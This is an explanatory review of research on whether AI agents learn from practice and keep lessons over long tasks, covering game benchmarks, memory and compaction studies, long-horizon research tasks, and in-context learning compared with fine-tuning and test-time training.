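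Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch hired, reviewed the first version of the test that month. It praised the game as "extremely well constructed" but argued that the setup made learning harder than necessary. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditors recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch tried 18 playthroughs, which made little difference. It rejected the other two suggestions because it wants to know how well models manage their notes without such help, but it agrees that the test probably understates how much models could learn.

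Epoch also tested people, using the same game engine and limit of ten playthroughs. It recruited 15 participants through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and 13 stayed in the experiment. The best one achieved all 21 objectives. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch measured each participant's learning as the difference between their best score in the first two playthroughs and their best score in the last two. This could exaggerate how much participants learned, because they knew the first games didn't count and might have played them carelessly, although Epoch saw no sign that anyone did. With so few participants, the comparison between humans and AI is only approximate.

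GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test was supposed to measure. The strategy was legitimate, and the best human player had also used it, but Epoch banned the card to keep the test from depending on a single trick. Earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, and the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models that Epoch checked.

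An agent might notice such a card's potential by reading its text carefully rather than through practice, so the learning score is better evidence of learning than a high score with the card. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved 5 more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one experimental setting, compared with 2 to 3 more for other leading models. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, Ou has since named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not on that list, perhaps because its large gain came from only one setting.

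The July conclusion that AI doesn't improve at this game with practice is therefore out of date. It is less clear what the newer models learn. Every playthrough covers the same five days, so an agent could raise its score by writing down where to find the objectives, without getting better at the game. A fall in fatigue per round would be evidence of better tactics. The full campaign lasts 20 to 25 days, so Epoch could also check whether practising the first five days helps agents play the later ones.

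### More familiar games

Epoch's newer test, SpireClimb, uses Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player also builds a deck and must plan far ahead. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat the game months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra now wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, Astra wins 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

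Models have learned a lot about Slay the Spire in training because the game is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, compared with about 95% for the best humans. That setting is easier than the original's highest difficulty, but the result suggests the models were not relying only on what they had learned about the first game. These win rates measure how well models play, but not whether they improve from one run to the next.

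Practice that changes a model's weights can greatly improve its play. *Amber Eye*, by a developer known as 8e9f, describes a neural network that started with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and played about 13.8 million games on a desktop computer over a month. It then won 90 out of 100 games at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. It also searched up to 262,000 positions before each move, so its success was not due to training alone.

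The longest of these experiments took place in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs and shared what they learned through a common memory. They succeeded after 27 hours, 605 deaths and 2,783 programs. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's realm after about 13 and a half hours, but needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. The agents kept working despite hundreds of failures. But Minecraft is one of the best-known games in the world, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they learned by playing and how much they already knew.

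An experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues suggests that AI agents often struggle to turn experience into better decisions. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes how 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games, and four kinds of AI agent built to improve themselves played the same games. Most of the students gradually stopped choosing the move with the greatest immediate benefit and started planning ahead. On a measure specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved. The AI agents' improvements were brief and inconsistent. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents reflected on their games but couldn't turn those reflections into reusable changes in play.

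### Why the two tests gave different results

Part of the contrast comes from comparing models of different ages. In July, no model had a verified score above 8% on ARC-AGI-3, and none improved at the board game Earthborne Rangers. Scores on both have risen since then, but in October, when Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, most leading models still gained only 2 to 3 objectives from eight more playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers.

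The best-supported explanation is that the tests require different kinds of knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, the main difficulty is discovering the rules, and a model that understands them can usually finish the level efficiently. In Earthborne Rangers, the models had the rulebook from the start and still played badly, even with a strategy guide. SpireClimb also fits this explanation. Astra excels at discovering rules, but it is far behind the best humans in this deep game, whose rules it knows.

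Chance probably makes learning harder too. A single trial can show what a key does in a game without chance, but in a card game a good deck can do badly because of an unlucky draw. Suppose a player achieves 12 objectives on average with one deck and 10 with another, and luck makes the results vary with a standard deviation of 3. After one playthrough with each, the worse deck would look better about 32% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 12 playthroughs with each deck, more than the test allows in total. But a good player doesn't have to rely on final scores, because each round shows which decisions caused fatigue. People improved under nearly the same conditions, so chance alone can't explain why the earlier models didn't.

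The feedback also differs. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can undo a move and finds out at the end of each level that its idea was right. In Earthborne Rangers, the full effect of a poor deck becomes clear only after hundreds of other decisions, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. This could plausibly explain the slower learning, but that is conjecture because neither test varied the feedback within the same game.

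The evidence about length is more direct. People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games within a few minutes, whereas ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers take at least 20 hours. Over a task that long, an agent has to rely on notes and summaries. Some models' scores in Earthborne Rangers shifted by 1 to 3 objectives when the software compacted the context at different times, and preserving Astra's reasoning made a bigger difference in ARC-AGI-3. Losing information therefore hurts performance in both tests, and an agent has more chances to lose it in the longer game.

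Finally, Astra may have trained on similar puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games. In the paper's view, something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether on purpose or not. In its test of Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the test's usual code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. There is no comparable evidence for Astra. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September could come from such training or from a general improvement in reasoning.

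Even if Astra trained on similar games, it still had to discover the rules of each private game while playing. Training would then have taught it how to learn such games, much as training taught Dong and colleagues' model to learn from tables of numbers. Epoch AI thinks focused training could also improve performance on Earthborne Rangers, and that AI companies had probably not made it a priority.

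## Keeping what was learned through a long task

An agent that works for days learns things early that it will need much later. A lesson from the first hour helps in the thirtieth only if the agent can still read it, in its context or its notes, and recognises that it applies. In tests so far, agents often kept useful information but failed to use it well.

### What can happen to a lesson

Suppose an agent is analysing a shop's database and finds a keyboard priced at 4,599. It works out that the shop stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. The agent will need this fact for many later questions but could lose it in several ways.

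The agent may draw the wrong lesson to begin with, for instance that all prices are in cents when only electronics prices are. If it gets the lesson right, the sentence stays in the context, but the model has to pick it out from more and more irrelevant queries, error messages and results. When the context is nearly full, the software compacts it, replacing it with a short summary that may omit the sentence or leave out the word "electronics". A note in a file survives compaction, but it only helps if the agent opens the file at the right moment. By then the lesson may be out of date, for instance because someone has moved the prices to a new column.

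How often a long task goes through compaction depends on how fast the context grows. Assume that it grows by 50,000 tokens an hour, that the software compacts it at 250,000 tokens, and that each summary takes up 10,000. The first compaction comes after 250,000 / 50,000 = 5 hours. Each summary then leaves room for 240,000 new tokens, so the next compactions follow every 4.8 hours. For a 40-hour task this gives

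1 + (40 − 5) / 4.8 ≈ 8.3,

or eight complete compactions. If each summary keeps a given lesson with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a lesson from the first hour is still there at the end in 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of cases. With a limit of a million tokens, the same task needs only two compactions, and the figure rises to 81%. The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because a lesson that stood out in one summary is likely to make it into the next.

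Larger context windows help. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test from the Chinese company ByteDance, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context limits of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks that lasted 12 hours. On a scale from 0 to 100, the version with the larger limit scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could keep notes and files, but these evidently did not make up for everything the smaller window lost. The gap narrowed slightly over time, though it should have widened if the losses had built up with every compaction. One reason may be that the agent's best work was saved in its files, and the score at any time was the best it had reached so far.

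### Six sequences with something to discover

Such a comparison measures how well an agent does on one task, but not how much earlier tasks help with later ones. Continual Learning Bench measures this directly, as the gain of a stateful run over a stateless one. The database task with the column "vrf" is one of its six sequences of related problems. In each sequence, the problems share a structure that nobody explains to the agent and that it could not know from training. Two or three experts in the field checked that each sequence was realistic and that experience should help. Most sequences also change partway through:

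| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Where a project keeps its code and tests | A second project replaces the first after nine bugs |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active after 30 and 60 scans |
| Predicting patients' survival | 20 | Which traits matter in a fictional disease | A new study every four problems, with its own column names and biases |
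| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | The owner restructures the database after question 20 |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | A different store's data each year |

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a way of remembering. The simplest way keeps the full history in the context. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes after each step and reads them before the next. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, which compact the conversation as it grows. The normalised gains below are averages over the six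 sequences, and the cost is for one run through all of them:

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
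| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.2 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement open to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems, but this doesn't hold for every model. Full context beat the notepad by 7 points with Sonnet 4.6, tied with Mem0 with GPT-5.4, and did slightly worse than the notepad with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error range from about 3 to 9 points, so much of the ranking is uncertain.

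The online leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues run with Snorkel AI gives different figures from the paper. Full-context Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code both score 24.1%, and the GPT-5.4 notepad scores 15.6%, twice its figure in the paper. The leaderboard still lists only these 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, although Snorkel's site ranks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other tests. Newer models may well do better, as they did at Earthborne Rangers.

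Most of the gain came from three of the six sequences. In radio monitoring, GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 out of 90 with full context and 19.8 without its history. An agent that sees only the current scan can't report a transmitter that is silent at the time, so the history supplied facts that were missing from the task. In the database sequence, Claude Code went from 8.2 to 22.1 out of 40. In sales forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with full context went from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 12, but it could also use earlier years' sales figures, which the stateless agent never saw.

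The gains were much smaller on the other three sequences. Hardly any system learned from the survival studies, where misleading correlations in each study hide the factors that matter. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with its notepad won about 202 fewer big blinds (the standard minimum bet) over 120 hands than it did with no history. So the gains were largest where the history contained facts or data the agent could reuse, and small where it had to infer a general pattern from noisy results.

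### Keeping old lessons and taking in new ones

When the database changes halfway through, a good learner keeps the lessons that still hold and replaces the others. Asawa and colleagues therefore split the normalised gain into two parts. "Stability" is the contribution of the first problem after each change, where the agent has only its older lessons to go on. "Plasticity" is the contribution of the remaining problems, where it has already had some experience of the new situation:

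stability = total gain on first problems / (number of problems × possible gain),

plasticity = total gain on other problems / (number of problems × possible gain).

The possible gain is the maximum score minus the stateless score, and stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. For example, an agent might work through ten problems with a change after the fifth, a stateless score of 0.40 and a maximum of 1. It gains nothing on the first problem, because it has no history yet, 0.20 on the first problem after the change, and 0.25 on each of the other eight. Stability is then 0.20 / (10 × 0.60) = 0.03, and plasticity is 2.00 / (10 × 0.60) = 0.33.

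This agent's older lessons helped almost as much right after the change as fresh experience did later, but stability makes up less than a tenth of the total because so few problems count towards it. A low stability score is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Comparisons between systems are more informative because all the systems face the same changes. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest within each stretch of similar problems. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 had almost no stability.

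Asawa and colleagues report that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. This is easy to do in the database sequence because, after question 20, the updated electronics prices are in a new column but the old column is still there. A query that uses the old column runs without an error and returns a plausible price, so the feedback is the agent's only sign that its knowledge is out of date.

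In one of the two failures documented in detail, an agent in the sales sequence decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. When its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it concluded it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. It gave the latest score more weight than everything it had already seen of the New York market.

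In the survival sequence, an agent reached its fifteenth problem with evidence from three earlier groups of studies. The new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent decided that these groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same estimate, which earned it almost no points. A better summary would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent still had the relevant evidence but didn't recognise that it should use it here.

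### How ACE edits its playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, designed ACE to fix two faults of ordinary summaries. Summaries tend to drop specialist details for brevity, and each rewrite loses more of them, which Zhang and colleagues call "context collapse". ACE attempts a task, reflects on what happened, and then decides what to add or change in the playbook. It makes small, structured edits instead of rewriting the whole text. Entries that no edit touches stay as they were, so they avoid the repeated losses that reduced a lesson's chance of surviving to 43% in the calculation above.

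Zhang and colleagues report that ACE beat other strong methods of adapting a context by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, it matched the leading commercial-grade agent while using a smaller open model. ACE's gain on Continual Learning Bench was also 8.6%, but Asawa and colleagues measured that gain against the same system without any history. A method can beat the alternatives and still miss most of the possible improvement.

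The kind of knowledge may also matter. In radio monitoring, an agent needs an exact list of frequencies. ACE gained only 0.02 points there, while GPT-5.4 with full context gained 26.4. A playbook of strategies is probably a poor way to store a long list of measurements. In bug fixing, where general advice about a project can help, ACE gained 1.6 points and full context gained 0.7, though the full-context figure is very uncertain. This pattern would explain why ACE did well on AppWorld and badly on average in the six sequences, but neither group tested this explanation.

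### Full records and written lessons

If models could state what they had learned in a few sentences, compaction would do little harm. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares written lessons with the full record of the same experience. Its agents do chores in a simulated home. At each step, an agent sees a picture and chooses an action from a list, and it fails if it takes more than three steps beyond the shortest solution. The benchmark has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced tasks that combine parts of several basic ones and take twice as many steps.

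Before each advanced task, the agent practised on two related basic tasks. It then had either the full trajectories of its practice in the context or only a short summary of skills that it had written itself. These are the shares of advanced tasks completed by two models in four harnesses:

| Harness | Model | No practice | Full trajectories | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 8% | 44% | 33% |
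| Hermes | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 16% | 34% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 5% | 35% | 38% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 12% | 39% | 22% |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 34% | 33% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 52% | 26% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 31% | 25% |

Practice helped in every case. Full trajectories did better than summaries in five pairs and worse in three, averaging about 35% compared with about 30% for summaries. With only 100 tasks, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But for GPT-5.6 Terra, full trajectories were 26 points better in Codex and 18 points worse in Hermes, so which form works better can depend on the harness.

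Huang and colleagues varied the number of practice tasks for Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses. A single task raised the success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%. Adding more tasks, up to six, didn't help further, and the rate went up and down without a clear trend.

The agents probably learned the conventions of the simulator more than they learned how to do chores. To pick up a cup in this simulator, an agent must walk to it, look at it and then pick it up. One practice task is enough to show this order, and after practice the share of impossible actions fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. This knowledge was still useful well beyond the practice tasks. In a harder version with six combined actions, Qwen3.8-Flash in Hermes completed 4% of tasks without practice, 32% with trajectories and 26% with a summary.

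### A faster start on new research tasks

In machine-learning research, a problem rarely has one correct sequence of steps, and lessons from one project may not apply to the next. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. The problems included forecasting electricity use, finding a formula that fits noisy data, and predicting categories from tables. A persistent agent kept its conversation, code and files from one problem to the next, while a reset agent started afresh each time.

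Persistent agents produced a valid solution sooner. The table gives the average time this took, followed by the persistent agent's lead over the reset agent, on a scale of 100 points, after a quarter of the time and in the solution it finally chose:

| Agent | First valid solution, reset | First valid solution, persistent | Lead after a quarter of the time | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 min | 7.7 min | 18.3 | −0.9 |
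| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 min | 6.1 min | 11.4 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 min | 9.5 min | 44.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 min | 7.7 min | 26.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 min | 8.4 min | 18.9 | 0.2 |

The early leads are large partly because an agent without a valid solution scores zero. By the deadline, only Sonnet 4.6 was still clearly ahead. Qin and colleagues also measured how much each agent improved after its first valid solution, and on this measure no agent benefited from its history. Experience helped the agents early on, often by giving them code they could reuse. Each result comes from a single pair of runs, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

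To separate lessons from saved code, Qin and colleagues had agents write "insight cards" about their experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, when it applied and what to do. A fresh agent then received the cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or none. Compared with no cards, related cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0, but unrelated cards raised them by nearly the same amounts, 14.9 and 4.8. For the other two models tested, related cards made almost no difference to the final score.

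Replacing the cards while keeping their format is a version of the third check for acquisition. The result suggests that the agents did not benefit from the specific lessons. Perhaps reading any careful account of earlier experiments prompted them to work more carefully. The experiment covers only four forecasting problems, so it can't rule out smaller or rarer benefits.

In individual cases, the content of the cards clearly did affect the work, for better or worse. One agent read cards from related problems and saw that its data might repeat every 96 steps. It checked and found a repeat at about 288 steps instead, but kept the general method from the cards. Its first solution had less than half the error of the first solution made with unrelated cards. On another problem, Sonnet 4.6 read cards that seemed to describe the same data and identify the best kind of model. It had a solution after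 9 minutes instead of 21, but did not look for a better one and ended up with a larger error.

Claude Opus 5 overapplied a sensible lesson. It missed its first deadline because it began with a long set of tests, so it wrote itself a rule to submit a valid solution within about three minutes and tune it afterwards. On a later problem it submitted a simple model early and tried only one more. The reset agent, which had never missed a deadline, made eight valid submissions and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the agent with the rule. Other programs running on the same machine may have contributed to the difference. The rule carried over intact from one task to the next, but it needed a condition, such as how much time to spend exploring after submitting a valid solution.

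### Assignments that build on one another

The largest test of this kind is the *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026). More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, from fields such as finance, law and engineering. In one series, the agent maintains a computer chip design. It lists the bug fixes in a newer version of the design, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the older chip, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and any assignment it doesn't reach counts as failed.

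Claude Code with Opus 5 did best among the 17 combinations of harness and model. It passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback after a failure and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 series. Across all 17 combinations, the feedback and second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points. To pass, an answer has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, so a single oversight can end a series, much as one could cause a model to fail a task on CL-bench.

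It is hard to tell from these scores how much the agents learned, because all agents kept their memories and skills across the whole exam and were not compared with agents that lost them between series. The researchers note that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require this comparison. Agents did pass later assignments more often once they had reached them. With two attempts, the median pass rate rose from 55% for the second assignment to 80% for the fifth. This could be a sign of learning, but it could also be because only agents that had done well in a series reached its later assignments.

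The choice of harness clearly affected scores. With the same six models and two attempts, Hermes averaged 28.2% and OpenClaw 16.8%. Hermes may retain lessons better, or it may just handle files and tools better. The *Continual Learning Exam* is a demanding test of connected work, and adding a reset comparison could make it a good test of learning.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* follows agents through much longer tasks. Its 134 tasks include software projects, scientific data analysis and mathematical proofs, and human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent works on a task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time, and it can submit its work to a hidden judge for a score or comments. Five models attempted each task three times. Together with further experiments, these attempts amounted to about 38,000 hours of work.

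Scores rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The ByteDance researchers found that the average for each model closely follows a log-sigmoid curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 1 and β = 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average over time. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours only, it predicted the rest to within about a point.

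They explain the curve by imagining that each task consists of many small parts, where solving one part helps with others. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, progress follows

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because few solved parts can help with the rest, and it slows again at the end because little remains to be solved. The parts are hypothetical, however, and three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. Individual tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps, so only the average over many tasks is smooth. A smooth rising average is also less surprising because a best-so-far score can't fall.

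*EdgeBench* also compares generations of models by their "learning speed", the number of points they gain in two hours. It uses 18 tasks on which all the models start from a similar score of about 7 points. This speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it doubled about every three months according to a trend fitted to the leading models. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their best score, though newer models did not always submit more often. The similar starting scores make it less likely that newer models knew more of the answers beforehand. But a better programmer also improves a program faster without learning anything on the way, so the trend probably combines better learning with better engineering.

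The rising curves could also reflect luck, since an agent that keeps trying will sometimes find a better solution by chance. To test this, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so luck alone can't explain the improvement.

But the continuous run kept its files as well as its history. Someone who returns to a half-finished program will get further in two hours than someone who starts from nothing, even if they have learned nothing about programming. The 6.9-point advantage includes the value of both the saved work and any lessons learned, and the experiment can't separate them.

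In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, and it improved by learning which parts of its analysis were wrong and how to correct them. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and distance were poor, and the agent spent an hour adjusting the masses it had assumed.

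Giving a fresh agent the files but not the history would show how much of the advantage comes from saved work, and giving an experienced agent a similar new task would show whether it had acquired a skill. *EdgeBench* includes neither comparison. The closest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, whose persistent agents moved on to new problems with all their files and history and in most cases had lost their lead by the deadline. Those problems took half an hour, compared with half a day in *EdgeBench*, but on present evidence the *EdgeBench* curve mostly describes agents refining one piece of work.

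## What training adds that context does not

When an agent learns something useful, it can save the lesson as text and reread it, or its developer can train the lesson into the weights. These methods differ in how much data they need, how flexibly the model can use the lesson, how much they can store, how long the lesson lasts and how much they cost.

When there is little data, putting it in context usually works better than training on it. In the experiments with customers' messages, Bertsch and colleagues found that on most datasets, full fine-tuning did better only with far more examples than the context could hold. For Kalamang, a small translation model fine-tuned on the grammar book's sentences matched Gemini with the whole book in context when translating in one direction, but did worse in the other. These comparisons used test cases much like the training examples. Using new material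 in ways it never demonstrates is harder.

### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed that film. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can make such inferences after fine-tuning, and whether it can when the same material is in its context. The experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and made-up facts that it could not have known.

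Barrington comes from a set of 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, which other researchers wrote to study this problem. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model saw only the description and had to pick the right name from four. With the whole dataset in its context, Gemini was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose a name from a second group in the data, whose names sometimes came after the description.

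A likely reason is that fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" teaches the model to predict the film from the name, which doesn't require learning to predict the name from the film. When the sentence is in the context, attention can match the film's title in the question to the title in the sentence and retrieve the name beside it.

The other tests used nonsense words. Given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context still beat fine-tuning here, but by less. In the syllogism test, the material said that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six statements. Context did much better than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still beat chance, perhaps because loose associations between the words sometimes lead to the right conclusion.

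The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with a nonsense word for every noun, verb and adjective. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts, possibly because related facts pointed to the same answer. Putting articles in the context worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and syllogisms, but hardly helped with categories that the articles mentioned in only one fact. Lampinen and colleagues put just an eighth of the articles in the context, because the model made more mistakes with longer contexts.

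Another test used invented rules for transforming formulas, similar to differentiation. The model saw some combinations of the rules and had to apply others. Learning in context again worked better than training, especially with few examples. This test is closer to a skill than the others, but Gemini already knew how to differentiate.

Fine-tuning can teach a model reversed facts if the training data state them explicitly. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the material in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from it, then fine-tuned Gemini on both the material and these additions. On the celebrity test, Gemini then scored nearly as well as it did with the material in context, and on several other tests it scored better.

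These results come from one 2024 model, and newer reasoning models may behave differently. The model could also already reverse statements and complete syllogisms before the experiment. Putting new facts in context let it apply those skills to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning stored the facts in a form that made this difficult.

### Why a longer context is harder to search

Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens so far, so each additional token takes a share. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. Suppose one token holds the answer, and its attention score is higher by Δ than the score of each of m irrelevant tokens. After the softmax, its share is

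share = 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ)).

A lead of 5 is plenty in a short text and almost useless in a long one:

| Irrelevant tokens | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 13.8 |

To keep the same share of attention, the answer needs a lead in attention score over the other tokens that grows with the logarithm of the context length. With fixed weights, the actual lead may not keep up. Extended reasoning may not solve this, because the model writes each reasoning token with the same diluted attention. If a reasoning token gives the answer 1% of its attention, at most 1% of what it takes from the context comes from the answer.

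Bansal and colleagues saw the effect in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In one test, the models had to find a faulty line in code that ranged from 5 to 10,000 lines. In the other, they had to find one wrong entry in a bank's records. Accuracy fell steeply as the text grew, and extended reasoning helped mainly with short texts.

The theory describes the worst case, in which a large share of the other tokens look almost as relevant as the right one, but often the share is smaller. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer with ordinary attention found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 99% of the time. It found a long random identifier 64% of the time, both in 128,000 tokens and in 8,000. A faulty line of code is harder to find because thousands of correct lines resemble it.

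As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues propose a form of test-time training, which updates some of the weights while the model is in use. The model first reads the whole context once and stores the keys and values. The software then picks a random stretch of 128 tokens, has the model predict each next token in it, and takes a gradient step that changes only the query matrices W_Q. After 32 of these steps, the model answers the question. The stored keys and values remain valid, so the model doesn't have to read the context again. Updating all the weights would make them invalid, and with a context of 100,000 tokens, one such step would take as much computing as writing about 120,000 tokens.

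The theory behind the method considers a training step that raises the share of the right token. If k* is that token's key and μ is the average of all keys, weighted by their current shares, the step moves the query in the direction

k* − μ.

In theory, each update moves the query towards the right key and away from the average key. But this assumes that the right token is known during training. The actual procedure only trains the model to predict random parts of the text, so the theory doesn't guarantee that it will help with a particular question. The better evidence is that, in the two search tests, the updated model kept much more attention on the right tokens as the text grew.

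The updates also raised scores on more realistic tasks. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on subsets of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on subsets of ZeroScrolls, two collections of tasks with long documents. On questions about long dialogues, its score rose from 30.8 to 43.6. The method also beat extended reasoning on average when both used the same amount of computation, with 32 steps of 128 tokens for the method and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. On summaries, the gains were smaller and similar to those from reasoning. Even on these tasks, then, the updates seem to help a model look up what it has read.

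### Updating the weights while reading

Tandon and colleagues use test-time training to replace most of the context. Their model can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. Anything older has to survive in the weights, which the software updates after every 1,000 tokens:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (average gradient of the prediction error on those 1,000 tokens).

A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. These updates change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these layers also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect older knowledge.

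Ordinary training prepares a model poorly for updating its weights during use, because it produces weights that predict well as they are, and these may not be good weights to start updating from. Tandon and colleagues therefore include the updates in training. The model reads each training text as it would in use, updating its weights as it goes, and the main training process adjusts the starting weights to reduce the resulting error. They first tried this on a small model without any attention. Updates hardly helped after conventional training, but after the new training the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

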